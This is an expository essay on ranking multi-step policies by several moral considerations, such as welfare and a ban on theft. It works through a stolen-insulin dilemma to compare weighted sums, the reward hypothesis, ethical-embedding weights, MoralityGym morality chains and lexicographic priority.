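# Ranking policies by several moral considerations without reducing worth to one number

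## The problem, and a dilemma about stolen insulin

A policy is a complete plan that specifies an action for every situation an agent may reach and every time the agent may reach it. People and machines that act over time under uncertainty choose between policies, and several moral considerations may bear on the choice at once, such as the welfare of each person affected and a ban on breaking the law. Several fields contribute to the question of how to rank policies in light of all these considerations. Planning research supplies the models, and machine ethics, which tries to build moral judgement into machines' decisions, has produced many of the concrete proposals. Decision theory and moral philosophy supply most of the tests that a proposal has to pass.

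The standard answer in planning research is to reduce everything to one number. Each event earns a reward, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total, which is the average total over all possible courses of events, weighted by their probability. According to the "reward hypothesis" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, all goals and purposes can be described this way. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that somebody must supply a function that turns several values into one, and must then restate the whole problem so that the single values add up over time. Either step may be impossible, impractical or unwelcome. In one of their examples, a railway line would make a city's transport more efficient but spoil a beautiful view, and the designer may have no figure for the lost beauty.

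Moral cases add another difficulty. If an injury counts −10 and a death −100, then ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes this as counterintuitive. A larger penalty for death only raises the number of injuries that are as bad as one death.

### Why a plan needs a judgement of its own

Ethical principles usually concern single acts, and judging a plan by applying them to each of its acts in turn can forbid too much. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, consider a utilitarian who judges every act in isolation. This person must refuse any step that temporarily lowers welfare, even when the step is necessary for a much larger gain later.

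The method can also permit too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the "self-torturer", who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week the self-torturer may move up one setting and collect $10,000, but can never permanently go back. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each step looks worth taking, but taking them all leads to excruciating pain that no amount of money makes up for. No single step was the mistake, so we can fault the choices only by judging the series as a whole.

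Some considerations seem to apply to each act separately. Under the deontological principle as Lindner and colleagues define it, a plan is permissible exactly when none of its acts is bad in itself, so it is enough to check the acts one by one. But the plans in their model involve no chance. When chance is involved, a plan may lead to a forbidden act in only some cases, so even an absolute ban requires judging the plan as a whole. For example, somebody has to decide whether a 40 per cent chance of committing a theft already breaks a rule against stealing.

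### States, histories and worth

The usual model for choices of this kind is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, and a probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. This probability does not depend on how the agent reached *s*. The model also has a starting state *s*₀ and, in the version relevant here, a horizon *H*, the number of steps before the problem ends.

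A policy, written π, gives an action π(*s*, *t*) for each state *s* and time *t*. The action depends on time because an act that makes sense with two hours left may not make sense with one. A history *h* is a complete sequence of alternating states and actions that a policy may produce, from the start to the horizon. Its probability *P*(*h*) is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A policy normally leads to several possible histories, whose probabilities sum to 1.

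An ordinary Markov decision process attaches a numerical reward to each step. Kolker and colleagues replace this reward with moral considerations and call the result a Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process. A moral consideration *c* is one source of moral judgement, such as a person's welfare or a duty not to steal. It assigns a worth, *w*, to a step or a policy, which may be a number, a yes or no, or something richer. Each consideration has a way of assigning worth to a single step, an aggregation rule *Q* that combines worth across possible outcomes and later steps, and a preference relation that specifies which worth is better. A moral theory, such as utilitarianism, then uses one or more considerations to compare policies.

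One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one. A policy is undominated if no other policy dominates it. A dominated policy is hard to defend, but discarding every dominated policy usually leaves more than one. A single number makes any two policies comparable from a given starting point, but with several considerations, as Roijers and colleagues explain, the ordering is only partial. If π is better on one consideration and π′ on another, the model doesn't determine which policy is better overall, so a further rule is needed.

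A rule of this kind ranks policies at the start. The ranking is consistent over time if the top-ranked policy π still comes first in every state and at every time to which it can lead, when the agent compares what remains of π with the other plans still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a failure of consistency in which a person always plans to save for retirement but, as each chance to save comes close, prefers one more small indulgence. There, the nearness of the reward changes the person's preferences. A ranking can also fail when the agent's values don't change, because the probabilities to which the rule applies change as time passes. Ranking by an expected sum of utility avoids this problem, by a principle due to the mathematician Richard Bellman. Whether other rules avoid it depends on how they combine worth.

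### Two jobs for one rule

Ranking policies by several considerations involves two jobs that are easy to confuse. The first is to combine worth over chances and time within a single consideration. For welfare, the common method adds up the gains and losses along each history and averages the totals, weighted by probability. For an absolute ban on law-breaking, Kolker and colleagues instead count a policy as violating the ban if any outcome with a probability above zero violates it. The second job is to combine the considerations with one another, so that the agent can compare a loss of welfare with a breach of the law.

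The order of the jobs can change the answer. Suppose two people need the same medicine, and what matters is how well the worse-off person fares. A coin toss would give one of them a benefit of 10 and the other nothing. Splitting the medicine wastes a little of it but gives each person a certain 4. If the agent averages first, the coin toss gives each person an average of 5 and wins by 5 to 4. If the agent first looks at how the worse-off person fares in each history, the coin toss always leaves someone with nothing, and the split wins by 4 to 0.

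Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, match the possible orders to different kinds of situation. Averaging before combining suits a process that repeats many times, such as a company's servers processing large numbers of video-editing jobs a day. A patient goes through a course of treatment only once and won't experience the average outcome, so there it makes more sense to combine the considerations within each history and then average. Where the harm comes from a single moment, as with the force of a car's impact, it makes sense to combine them at each separate step. A plain weighted sum gives the same best policy in all these cases, but other functions may not. Mertens and colleagues work through a monthly schedule for three employees who share three tasks involving toxic substances, where a dose may do harm within a day, over a month or over years. The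 different orders led to different schedules, and none of them alone covers every kind of harm that a responsible employer would consider.

A moral dilemma that arises once is more like the patient's case than the company's. Averaging first is nonetheless perhaps the most common approach in research on several objectives, according to Mertens and colleagues, and it is convenient because it leaves one figure per consideration. But it loses information about which evils occur together. We can't tell from a policy's expected welfare and its probability of law-breaking whether the deaths occur in the same histories as the thefts.

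### The Lost Insulin

The proposals conflict even on a small example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman's book *Risks and Wrongs* (1992). Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident. Before he lapses into a coma, he hurries to the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out. He gets in and takes the insulin he needs to survive. In Coleman's telling, Hal first makes sure that Carla will have enough for her own daily dose.

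Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, discusses the story alongside an earlier one by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a backpacker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture. Coleman and Feinberg hold that both intruders act rightly. They distinguish infringing a right, which means doing something that another person has a right that you not do, from violating it, which means doing so wrongly. In their view, Hal infringes Carla's right but would violate it only if he then failed to compensate her. Christie, a law professor, disagrees about compensation. He thinks a person who destroys property to save a human life owes none.

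So far the case sets a life against property. Bench-Capon brought it into computer science in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, which models the dispute as a network of arguments, each resting on life, on property or on a matter of fact. He noticed how much depends on Carla having insulin to spare. If that is in doubt, an opponent can object that Hal is endangering her life, which appeals to the same value as Hal's own defence. *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, later removed Coleman's safeguard, so that Carla will come to need the insulin Hal takes. She can replace it in time if either of them has money, but otherwise her life is under threat too. Their model sets out the possible consequences of each act but does not assign them probabilities.

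Kolker and colleagues supplied the probabilities, and with them the dilemma takes the form of a Markov decision process. Hal's regular delivery of insulin is two hours away, so *H* = 2. In each hour that he waits without insulin he dies with probability 0.6, and with probability 0.4 he lives and faces the choice again. If he steals Carla's insulin, there are four possible outcomes:

- both live, with probability 0.6, because Carla turns out not to need the insulin;
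- Hal alone dies, with probability 0.15, because the stolen insulin is not enough;
- Carla alone dies for want of her insulin, with probability 0.15;
- both die, with probability 0.1.

Each death contributes −10 to utility, whoever dies, and nothing else affects it. After the theft, survivors face no further risk before the delivery. These figures are stipulated and have no medical basis. They sharpen the conflict because Hal's need now conflicts with Carla's survival as well as with the law.

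### Three policies and their numbers

Hal makes at most two decisions, one at the start and another after an hour if he is still alive and has not yet stolen the insulin. He therefore has three possible policies: "steal now", "wait, then steal" and "wait twice". Two considerations, expected utility and the probability that Hal breaks the law, are enough to create a conflict over which policy is best.

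For "steal now", the expected utility is the sum over the four outcomes:

0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5.

Hal is certain to break the law, so the pair for this policy is (−5, 1).

It is easiest to work out the policies that begin with waiting from the end backwards. Suppose that Hal is alive after an hour and still has no insulin. Stealing at that point is worth −5, as before. Waiting for the second hour is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 0 = −6. Now go back to the start. Under either policy Hal dies in the first hour with probability 0.6, and reaches the second decision with probability 0.4. For "wait, then steal" the expected utility is therefore

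0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8,

and Hal breaks the law only if he lives long enough to do it, with probability 0.4. The pair is (−8, 0.4). For "wait twice" the sum is

0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−6) = −8.4,

with no law-breaking at all, which gives (−8.4, 0).

The histories confirm the last figure. If Hal waits twice, he dies in the first hour with probability 0.6 and in the second with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, as Kolker and colleagues also calculate, and he lives to see the delivery with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A total chance of death of 0.84, at −10, comes to −8.4. Separating the deaths by person gives a fuller view:

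| Policy | Probability that Hal dies | Probability that Carla dies | Expected utility | Probability of law-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal now | 0.25 | 0.25 | −5 | 1 |
| Wait, then steal | 0.70 | 0.10 | −8 | 0.4 |
| Wait twice | 0.84 | 0 | −8.4 | 0 |

No policy dominates another. "Steal now" is best for utility and worst for the law, "wait twice" is the reverse, and "wait, then steal" falls between them on both. Each step down the table reduces both welfare and the chance of law-breaking.

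"Wait, then steal" is undominated only if law-breaking is treated as a matter of degree and chance devices are ruled out. On the yes-or-no record that Kolker and colleagues use, any chance of theft is already a violation, so the two policies that include theft tie on the law, and "steal now" dominates "wait, then steal" because its expected utility is −5 rather than −8. If Hal could draw lots, stealing now with probability 0.4 and otherwise waiting twice, he would break the law with the same probability as under "wait, then steal", 0.4, but have a better expected utility of 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × (−8.4) = −7.04. Kolker and colleagues exclude such policies, partly for simplicity and partly because, they suggest, randomness may have no place in ethical decisions. The better legal score of "wait, then steal" is also odd, because Hal never decides against theft. The probability of law-breaking falls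 from 1 to 0.4 only because in the remaining cases he dies before he can steal.

Now suppose that Hal has waited and survived the first hour. "Steal now", as a plan for that hour, is no longer open to him. He can steal, at (−5, 1), or wait again, at (−6, 0). At the start, "wait, then steal" had 0.4 more utility than "wait twice" and a 0.4 higher probability of theft. An hour later, both differences have grown to 1. The rate of exchange is unchanged, so a rule that depends only on that rate will rank the two options the same way at both times. A rule that depends on the size of the amounts, or that treats a certain theft differently from a possible one, may rank them differently. We can therefore test any proposal for ranking the three policies by asking which policy comes first at the start and, if that policy begins with waiting, whether it still comes first once Hal has survived the hour.

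## Adding considerations up with weights

The simplest rule for combining considerations gives each one a weight and adds them up. If a policy π has worth *V*₁(π) on the first consideration, *V*₂(π) on the second and so on, its score is

*w*₁*V*₁(π) + *w*₂*V*₂(π) + … + *w*ₙ*V*ₙ(π),

where every weight *w* is above zero, and the policy with the highest score comes first. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them leaves the ranking as it was. In Hal's case we can keep expected utility as it stands and deduct a penalty *p* for law-breaking. A policy with expected utility *U* and probability of law-breaking *L* then scores *U* − *pL*. The penalty works as a rate of exchange. Since a death counts −10, a penalty of 5 makes a theft exactly half as bad as a death.

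The rule is appealing partly because it is convenient. Averaging before or after combining the considerations gives the same weighted sum, so the weighted total can serve as the reward in an ordinary Markov decision process, and the usual algorithms work on it. The policy with the highest total is also always undominated, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher total. But convenience is a weak reason to score a theft on the same scale as other considerations. The more serious case for a single number comes from decision theory.

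### The axioms behind a single number

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern began with preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply their four axioms to an agent whose outcomes are whole histories:

- **Completeness.** For any two prospects *A* and *B*, either *A* is at least as good as *B*, or *B* is at least as good as *A*, or both.
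- **Transitivity.** If *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
- **Independence.** *A* is at least as good as *B* exactly when a mixture of *A* and *C* is at least as good as a mixture of *B* and *C* in the same proportions.
- **Continuity.** If *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* at least as good as *C*, then some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.

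Bowling and colleagues give an example of independence. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one with the same odds that gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if some utility function *u* assigns each history a number such that one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

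A person who accepts all four axioms still needs a further argument for adding the considerations up, because the theorem gives each history a number that need not be a sum of separate considerations. One function that fits the axioms subtracts 10 for each death and *p* for a theft. Another penalises the theft only in histories where Carla dies for lack of her insulin. Hal also can't use the theorem to work out how bad a theft is, since it takes his preferences between all prospects as given.

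Independence is one of two axioms that bear directly on the dilemma. "Wait, then steal" and "wait twice" both carry a 0.6 chance that Hal dies in the first hour, and they differ only in what he does if he survives. Independence therefore requires him to rank the two policies at the start just as he will rank stealing and waiting again if he survives. This links the axiom to consistency over time.

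An absolute ban breaks the continuity axiom. Let *A* be the prospect that Hal lives without stealing, *B* that he dies without stealing, and *C* that he steals and both people live. If nothing can outweigh a theft, *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*. Continuity then requires that some gamble between *A* and *C* be exactly as good as *B*. But if even a small chance of theft is too much, any gamble with some chance of *C* is worse than *B*, and a gamble with no chance of *C* is just *A*, which is better than *B*. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that without continuity, the other axioms lead to a list of numbers in strict order of priority instead of one number.

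Completeness is open to doubt for a different reason. It allows us to be indifferent between two options, as when an apple and a banana would please us equally, but it rules out being unable to compare them. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether we can compare virtues such as justice and mercy, and note that Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without completeness in 1962.

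### From one number to a stream of rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It receives reward at each step, so a number for each complete history is not specific enough. Given a utility function, we can always define the reward for a step as the change in utility it causes, but that change may depend on everything that happened before. Bowling and colleagues therefore ask when a reward can depend on the latest step alone.

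Their answer is a fifth axiom. Put the same step *t* in front of two prospects, and the strength of the preference between them must shrink by a fixed factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, or stay the same. They prove that all five axioms hold exactly when there is a reward *r* with

*u*(*t* · *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*),

where *t* · *h* is the history *h* with the step *t* in front of it.

Some ordinary moral views fail this condition. For example, someone might think that a first theft carries a penalty of 5 and that later thefts add nothing. After the first theft, the difference between a future with a theft and one without drops from 5 to 0, so γ would have to be 0. But a future death matters as much as before, so γ would also have to be 1. The usual fix is to let the state record whether the agent has already stolen. Hal can steal only once, so his penalty doesn't require this record.

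The reward hypothesis thus becomes a claim that all goals meet five conditions, and Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor reject it outright. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly finds that a sum of rewards is enough only if preferences satisfy an additivity axiom as well as the original four. It also notes that the hypothesis is trivially true when the goal is to follow one particular policy, since we can give a reward of +1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for every other action. This doesn't help with a moral dilemma, because we would need to know the right policy before we could write the reward.

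*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the deeper objection that people who accept the hypothesis limit themselves, without noticing, to expressing goals that involve no incomparability or incommensurability (the lack of a common measure). For example, someone who thinks that Hal's life and Carla's right to her property have no common measure cannot express that view in a reward function.

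### A price on theft

With Kolker and colleagues' figures and a penalty of *p*, "steal now" scores −5 − *p*, "wait, then steal" scores −8 − 0.4*p*, and "wait twice" scores −8.4 regardless of *p*. The table gives the scores at the three values of *p* where two policies tie.

| Policy | Score | *p* = 1 | *p* = 3.4 | *p* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal now | −5 − *p* | −6 | −8.4 | −10 |
| Wait, then steal | −8 − 0.4*p* | −8.4 | −9.36 | −10 |
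| Wait twice | −8.4 | −8.4 | −8.4 | −8.4 |

"Steal now" wins when *p* is below 3.4, and "wait twice" wins when *p* is above 3.4. "Wait, then steal" never wins, because it beats "wait twice" only if *p* is below 1 and "steal now" only if *p* is above 5. It comes closest when *p* is 3.4, where it trails the other two by 0.96.

A graph shows how an undominated policy can fail to be best at any penalty. With the probability of law-breaking on the horizontal axis and expected utility on the vertical one, "wait twice" is at (0, −8.4), "wait, then steal" at (0.4, −8) and "steal now" at (1, −5). Points with the same score lie on a straight line of slope *p*, and the best policy is the first point that such a line touches as it moves down from above. A flat line touches "steal now" first and a steep one touches "wait twice". The straight line between these two points has a slope of 3.4, and its height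 at 0.4 on the horizontal axis is −7.04, the utility Hal would get by drawing lots. "Wait, then steal" lies 0.96 below it, so a line coming down from above always touches one of the other two points first. Researchers call the set of policies that are best for some choice of weights the convex hull, and a policy can be undominated without belonging to it.

Losing "wait, then steal" may not matter much, but in other cases the policy in the dent may be the one most people would want. In the earlier example, a medicine that two people need can bring 10 to one of them or 4 to each. If the weights on the two people add up to 1, giving everything to the person with the larger weight scores at least 5, while the split always scores 4, so no weights select the split. A utility function that scores each history by how well the worse-off person does selects the split and satisfies all four axioms,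 so the problem comes from the weighted adding and not from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

The ranking holds over time because it depends only on the exchange rate between utility and theft. If *p* is above 3.4, Hal waits at first. If he survives the hour, he waits again, since at that point any penalty above 1 is enough to make him wait. If *p* is below 3.4, he steals at once and has no later decision to make.

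### Weights that imitate a strict order

To rank policies by strict priority, we compare them on the highest consideration first and use the next only to break ties. A weighted sum can often pick the same policy, even though it allows trade-offs and strict priority does not. With any penalty above 3.4, Hal waits twice, as he would if he put the law strictly first. With any smaller positive penalty, he steals now, as he would if he put welfare first.

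Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a method called ethical embedding. Their agent receives an individual reward for its own task and a separate ethical reward that penalises breaches of norms and credits praiseworthy acts. A policy is ethical if its totals for norms and for praiseworthiness are each the best possible. The designer wants the ethical policy that does best at the task. They therefore look for a weight on the ethical reward, as small as possible, that ensures every policy with the highest combined score is ethical and does as well at the task as any ethical policy can.

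They prove that a large enough weight always exists if the problem is finite and has at least one ethical policy. Hal's case illustrates why, with the law as the ethical objective and utility as the individual one. "Steal now" has 3.4 more utility than "wait twice" and a 1.0 higher probability of theft, so it scores below "wait twice" once the weight exceeds 3.4 ÷ 1 = 3.4. For "wait, then steal", the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1. A finite problem has finitely many policies that don't randomize, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any weight above it is enough.

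To find the weight, the researchers compute the relevant part of the convex hull, pick out the two policies on it with the highest ethical totals, and solve for the weight at which the more ethical of the two overtakes the other. This avoids comparing every policy.

Their test case is a "public civility game" on a small grid. An agent finds rubbish blocking its way, with another agent close by. It earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for every other step. It also earns an ethical reward of 10 for pushing the rubbish into a wastebasket, and loses 10 for throwing it at the other agent. Three policies are each best for some weight on the ethical reward. The first ignores ethics and scores 4.67 on the task and −5 on ethics. The second avoids hitting the other agent, scoring 1.43 and 1.2, and the third takes the rubbish to the basket, scoring 0.59 and 2.4. The third overtakes the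 second when the weight exceeds (1.43 − 0.59) ÷ (2.4 − 1.2) = 0.7. With a weight of 0.71, an agent using a basic learning algorithm settled on the third policy in fewer than 1,500 rounds.

The guarantee covers only optimal policies. At a weight of 0.71, the third policy scores 2.294 and the second 2.282, so a learner that stops just short of the optimum could easily end up with the less ethical policy. A larger weight would widen the margin but interfere more with the agent's original task.

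The size of such a weight depends on the scale of the rewards, so it does not measure how much civility matters. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) returned to the same game but set the ethical rewards at 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10. The smallest weight rose from 0.7 to 7, while the behaviour stayed the same.

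The same is true with more than two considerations. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, prove that for any strict order of values in a finite problem, some set of positive weights reproduces that order. The proof combines the lower values into a single reward, one at a time, so that there are never more than two to compare. They tested the method on a simulated car that ranks safety first, the comfort of the ride second and arriving last. Weights of 0.75 on safety and 0.55 on comfort were enough, against a weight of 1 on arriving. A car rewarded only for arriving had penalties of 20 on safety and 7.5 on comfort, and scored 10 on arriving. With the weights, both penalties fell to zero and the score on arriving fell to 6. A later version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising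 alignment with value systems* (2026), reports that the car behaves differently when the values are ranked in a different order.

Finding the weights can take hours of computation. On artificial grid problems, the method took a little under five hours with seven values and over 800,000 states, nearly all of it spent computing the convex hull. The time grew exponentially with the number of values, and 13 of the 64 configurations took more than ten hours.

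A more basic limitation is that a weight that works in one problem may fail in another. Suppose that an hour without insulin were certain to kill Hal. Waiting would then score −10, and the penalty for breaking the law would have to be above 5 for the law to come first. A penalty of 4, chosen for the original dilemma, would no longer prevent the theft. In problems with a continuous range of choices, there may be no sufficient weight. Suppose an agent can choose any risk *r* of breaking the law, and the benefit is the square root of *r*. With a weight *w* on the law, the score is √*r* − *wr*, which is above zero for every positive risk smaller than 1/*w*². So whatever the weight, some risk scores higher than no risk, whereas strict priority for the law allows none.

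This helps reconcile the theorem with a remark in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which uses Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics as an example of ranked objectives. According to the paper, there is generally no straightforward way to write the laws as a single reward without sometimes giving the agent a reason to favour a lesser law. Its agents learn without being given a model of their environment, whereas Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute their weights from a complete model of the problem. A designer without such a model has to guess the weights.

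### Morality chains

One way to guess is to decide in advance how small a difference is worth noticing. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, do this with what they call a morality chain, a list of norms in order of priority. Each norm gives a policy a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is full compliance. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and the other weights follow by working upwards:

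weight of a norm = (sum of all the weights below it + 1) ÷ β.

Here β is the smallest difference in score that counts as significant. If β is 0.01 and there are two norms, the higher one has a weight of (1 + 1) ÷ 0.01 = 200. A third norm above these would have a weight of 20,200, and a fourth more than two million. A policy's overall score is its weighted total divided by the sum of the weights.

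Their running example is a variant of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless the agent diverts it towards three others or pushes a bystander in front of it, killing one. One possible ranking puts a norm against harming someone by direct personal action above a norm of minimizing deaths, which is scored as 1 minus a fifth of the number of deaths. Doing nothing then scores (200 × 1 + 0) ÷ 201, or about 0.995. Diverting the trolley scores (200 × 1 + 0.4) ÷ 201, about 0.997, and pushing the bystander scores (0 + 0.8) ÷ 201, about 0.004. So the agent should divert the trolley. If the two norms swap places, pushing scores highest, at about 0.796.

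MoralityGym contains 98 environments of this type, laid out as grids with tracks, levers and people, animals or robots at risk, and it keeps the task reward separate from the moral cost. Rosen and colleagues compared a policy of random actions with four methods based on standard reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO was trained on the task reward alone. "Shaped" PPO was trained on a weighted sum, the task reward minus a multiple of the moral cost. PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) were trained to increase the task reward while keeping the moral cost below a limit. The table summarises the average scores that Rosen and colleagues report for 14 combinations of morality chain and scenario.

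| Method | Lowest score | Highest score | Combinations in which it did worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped PPO | 0.786 | 0.996 | 0 of 14 |
| CPO | 0.470 | 0.906 | 2 of 14 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.019 | 0.764 | 13 of 14 |
| PPO, task reward only | 0.019 | 0.520 | 12 of 14 |
| Random actions | 0.051 | 0.955 | – |

Shaped PPO came first in every combination. This is good evidence that an agent can learn a ranked set of norms from a weighted sum, but the comparison somewhat favours shaped PPO because the moral cost it learns from uses the same weights as the final score. High scores can also be easy to get. In one scenario where the agent can sacrifice itself, random actions scored 0.955, while CPO scored 0.849.

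The weighted total stops imitating strict priority when policies differ by less than the threshold β on the higher norm. Suppose one policy complies fully with the higher norm and not at all with the lower, for a weighted total of 200. Another falls short by 0.004 on the higher norm and complies fully with the lower, so it wins with a total of 200 × 0.996 + 1 = 200.2. If the higher norm forbids pushing people to their deaths and the score records how often the agent obeys, the winning policy pushes someone in four cases out of a thousand. A full gain on the lower norm can outweigh any shortfall smaller than 1/200, or 0.005, on the higher. Choosing a smaller β reduces the size of the shortfalls that can be outweighed, but some still can be.

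Such a shortfall would also be hard to detect. By default, MoralityGym estimates compliance from 100 trial runs, and a policy that breaks a norm in 0.4 per cent of runs has about a two-in-three chance of completing all 100 without a breach. Some people will feel that so small a risk should give way to a large enough benefit. They may be right, but that is a reason to want a trade-off, not to call the result a strict order. Rosen and colleagues also note that a chain cannot represent tragic dilemmas in which two conflicting norms are equally strong.

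### Rewards as moral reasons

Even when the weights select the right policy, we can ask what the rewards represent. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, address this question using metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies notions such as rightness, goodness and reasons across morality and other domains. A reward cannot represent rightness, because rewards come in degrees and an act is either right or wrong. It might represent a reason for or against an act, or how good or bad the act is in some respect.

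A single reward fits either reading badly. There are usually several reasons for and against an act, and they differ in kind. Going for a run is bad in that it is uncomfortable and good in that it improves your health, but a single number can represent only one respect in which an act is good. Knoks and Slavkovik also expect reasons to be more than numbers that we can always add up. They therefore prefer the work of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each value its own reward, to proposals with a single moral reward. They still object to its fixed order of values, because saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but the order of the two considerations might be reversed in other cases. They also doubt that the agent's own achievement is a moral value.

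A total also hides which considerations produced it. In the drowning child case, you were right to break the promise, but the promise still explains why you owe your friend an apology. Hal's totals lose this kind of information. With a penalty of 3.4 for theft, "steal now" and "wait twice" both score −8.4. The whole score for "wait twice" comes from the risk of Hal's death, while "steal now" loses 5 for the risk of death and 3.4 for the theft. If Coleman and Feinberg are right about compensation, only "steal now" leaves Hal owing Carla anything. An agent that keeps the separate terms can still report them. One that has learned only from the total can say little more to justify its choice than that it maximised its reward, which Knoks and Slavkovik call uninformative.

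The objection to a fixed order also applies to fixed weights, though less severely. The designer can make the penalty for a theft depend on the circumstances, such as whether the owner has insulin to spare. But each adjustment is a moral judgement that somebody has to make before the considerations are added up.

Defenders of weights can reply that every choice implies some trade-off, whether or not anyone writes down a number. If Hal waits twice, he gives up 3.4 units of expected utility to avoid a certain theft, so he acts as if a theft were at least that bad, and if he steals now, he acts as if it were no worse. Writing the number down at least lets people challenge it. In a footnote, Bowling and colleagues raise a stronger possibility, that if the reward hypothesis is true and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then a system that could achieve every goal would have to maximise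 expected reward, "at least implicitly". But this argument assumes the reward hypothesis, so it is no help to someone who doubts it.

The simpler reply is right that refusing to name a penalty for stealing doesn't remove the conflict, but this doesn't show that any single penalty fits all of a person's choices. Each choice sets a limit on the penalty, and limits from different comparisons may not agree. If Hal prefers "wait, then steal" to both alternatives, he acts as if the penalty were at least 5 and at most 1. A defender of weights will call this a mistake, and may well be right about Hal. It is harder to say the same of a person who would refuse to steal however many lives were at stake. This person's choices can be complete, transitive and perfectly predictable. Yet each increase in the stakes raises the lowest penalty that would explain the refusal, and no finite penalty explains every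 refusal.

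## Putting considerations in strict order

Someone who would refuse to steal however many lives were at stake ranks the law above welfare, so that welfare matters only between plans that are equally lawful. This goes further than setting a high penalty for theft, because it gives the law strict priority. Researchers also call such a ranking lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter at which two words differ.

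To apply the rule, we list a policy's worth on each consideration, from most to least important, as *V*₁(π), *V*₂(π) and so on. Policy π ranks above π′ if π is better on the first consideration where they differ, regardless of how they compare on later ones.

Hal's dilemma has two considerations, which can be ordered in two ways. If the law comes first, "wait twice" ranks highest, followed by "wait, then steal" and "steal now". If welfare comes first, the ranking is reversed. No two policies tie on either consideration, so the lower one never affects the ranking. Both rankings hold over time, since with the law first Hal waits again if he survives the hour, and with welfare first he steals at once.

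Welfare, the lower consideration, starts to matter if Hal has another lawful option. Suppose he can spend an hour phoning around for help, which cuts his risk of dying in that hour from 0.6 to 0.5. If he phones for both hours, his chance of death is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and his expected utility is −7.5. This plan ties with "wait twice" on the law, so the choice depends on welfare, and Hal should phone.

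### Hausner's theorem

Strict priority violates continuity but can satisfy the other three von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which are completeness, transitivity and independence. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences between prospects satisfy these three if and only if there is a list of utility functions *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*_d such that one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when its list of expected utilities is at least as high in strict order. If continuity also holds, one utility function is enough. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, notes that Hausner's general result allows infinitely long lists. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, state that *n* − 1 functions are always enough when there are *n* possible outcomes.

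Blume and colleagues sketch a proof that shows where the levels come from. Probabilities sum to 1, so a prospect over *n* outcomes is a point with *n* − 1 coordinates. Independence means that the ranking of two prospects depends only on the difference between them. The differences that count as improvements form a cone, which excludes zero because no prospect is better than itself. There is therefore a flat surface through zero with every improvement either on one side of it or within it, and the direction at right angles to this surface gives *u*₁. Improvements within the surface leave *u*₁ unchanged, so if there are any, we repeat the procedure inside the surface to find *u*₂. Each round removes one dimension, so the process stops after at most *n* − 1 rounds.

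The functions are less fixed than an ordinary utility function because we can add any multiple of a higher function to a lower one without changing the ranking. If the law comes first, for example, Hal could subtract 100 from his welfare score for every theft and still rank policies the same way. Welfare matters only between policies with the same probability of theft, so both policies would lose the same amount.

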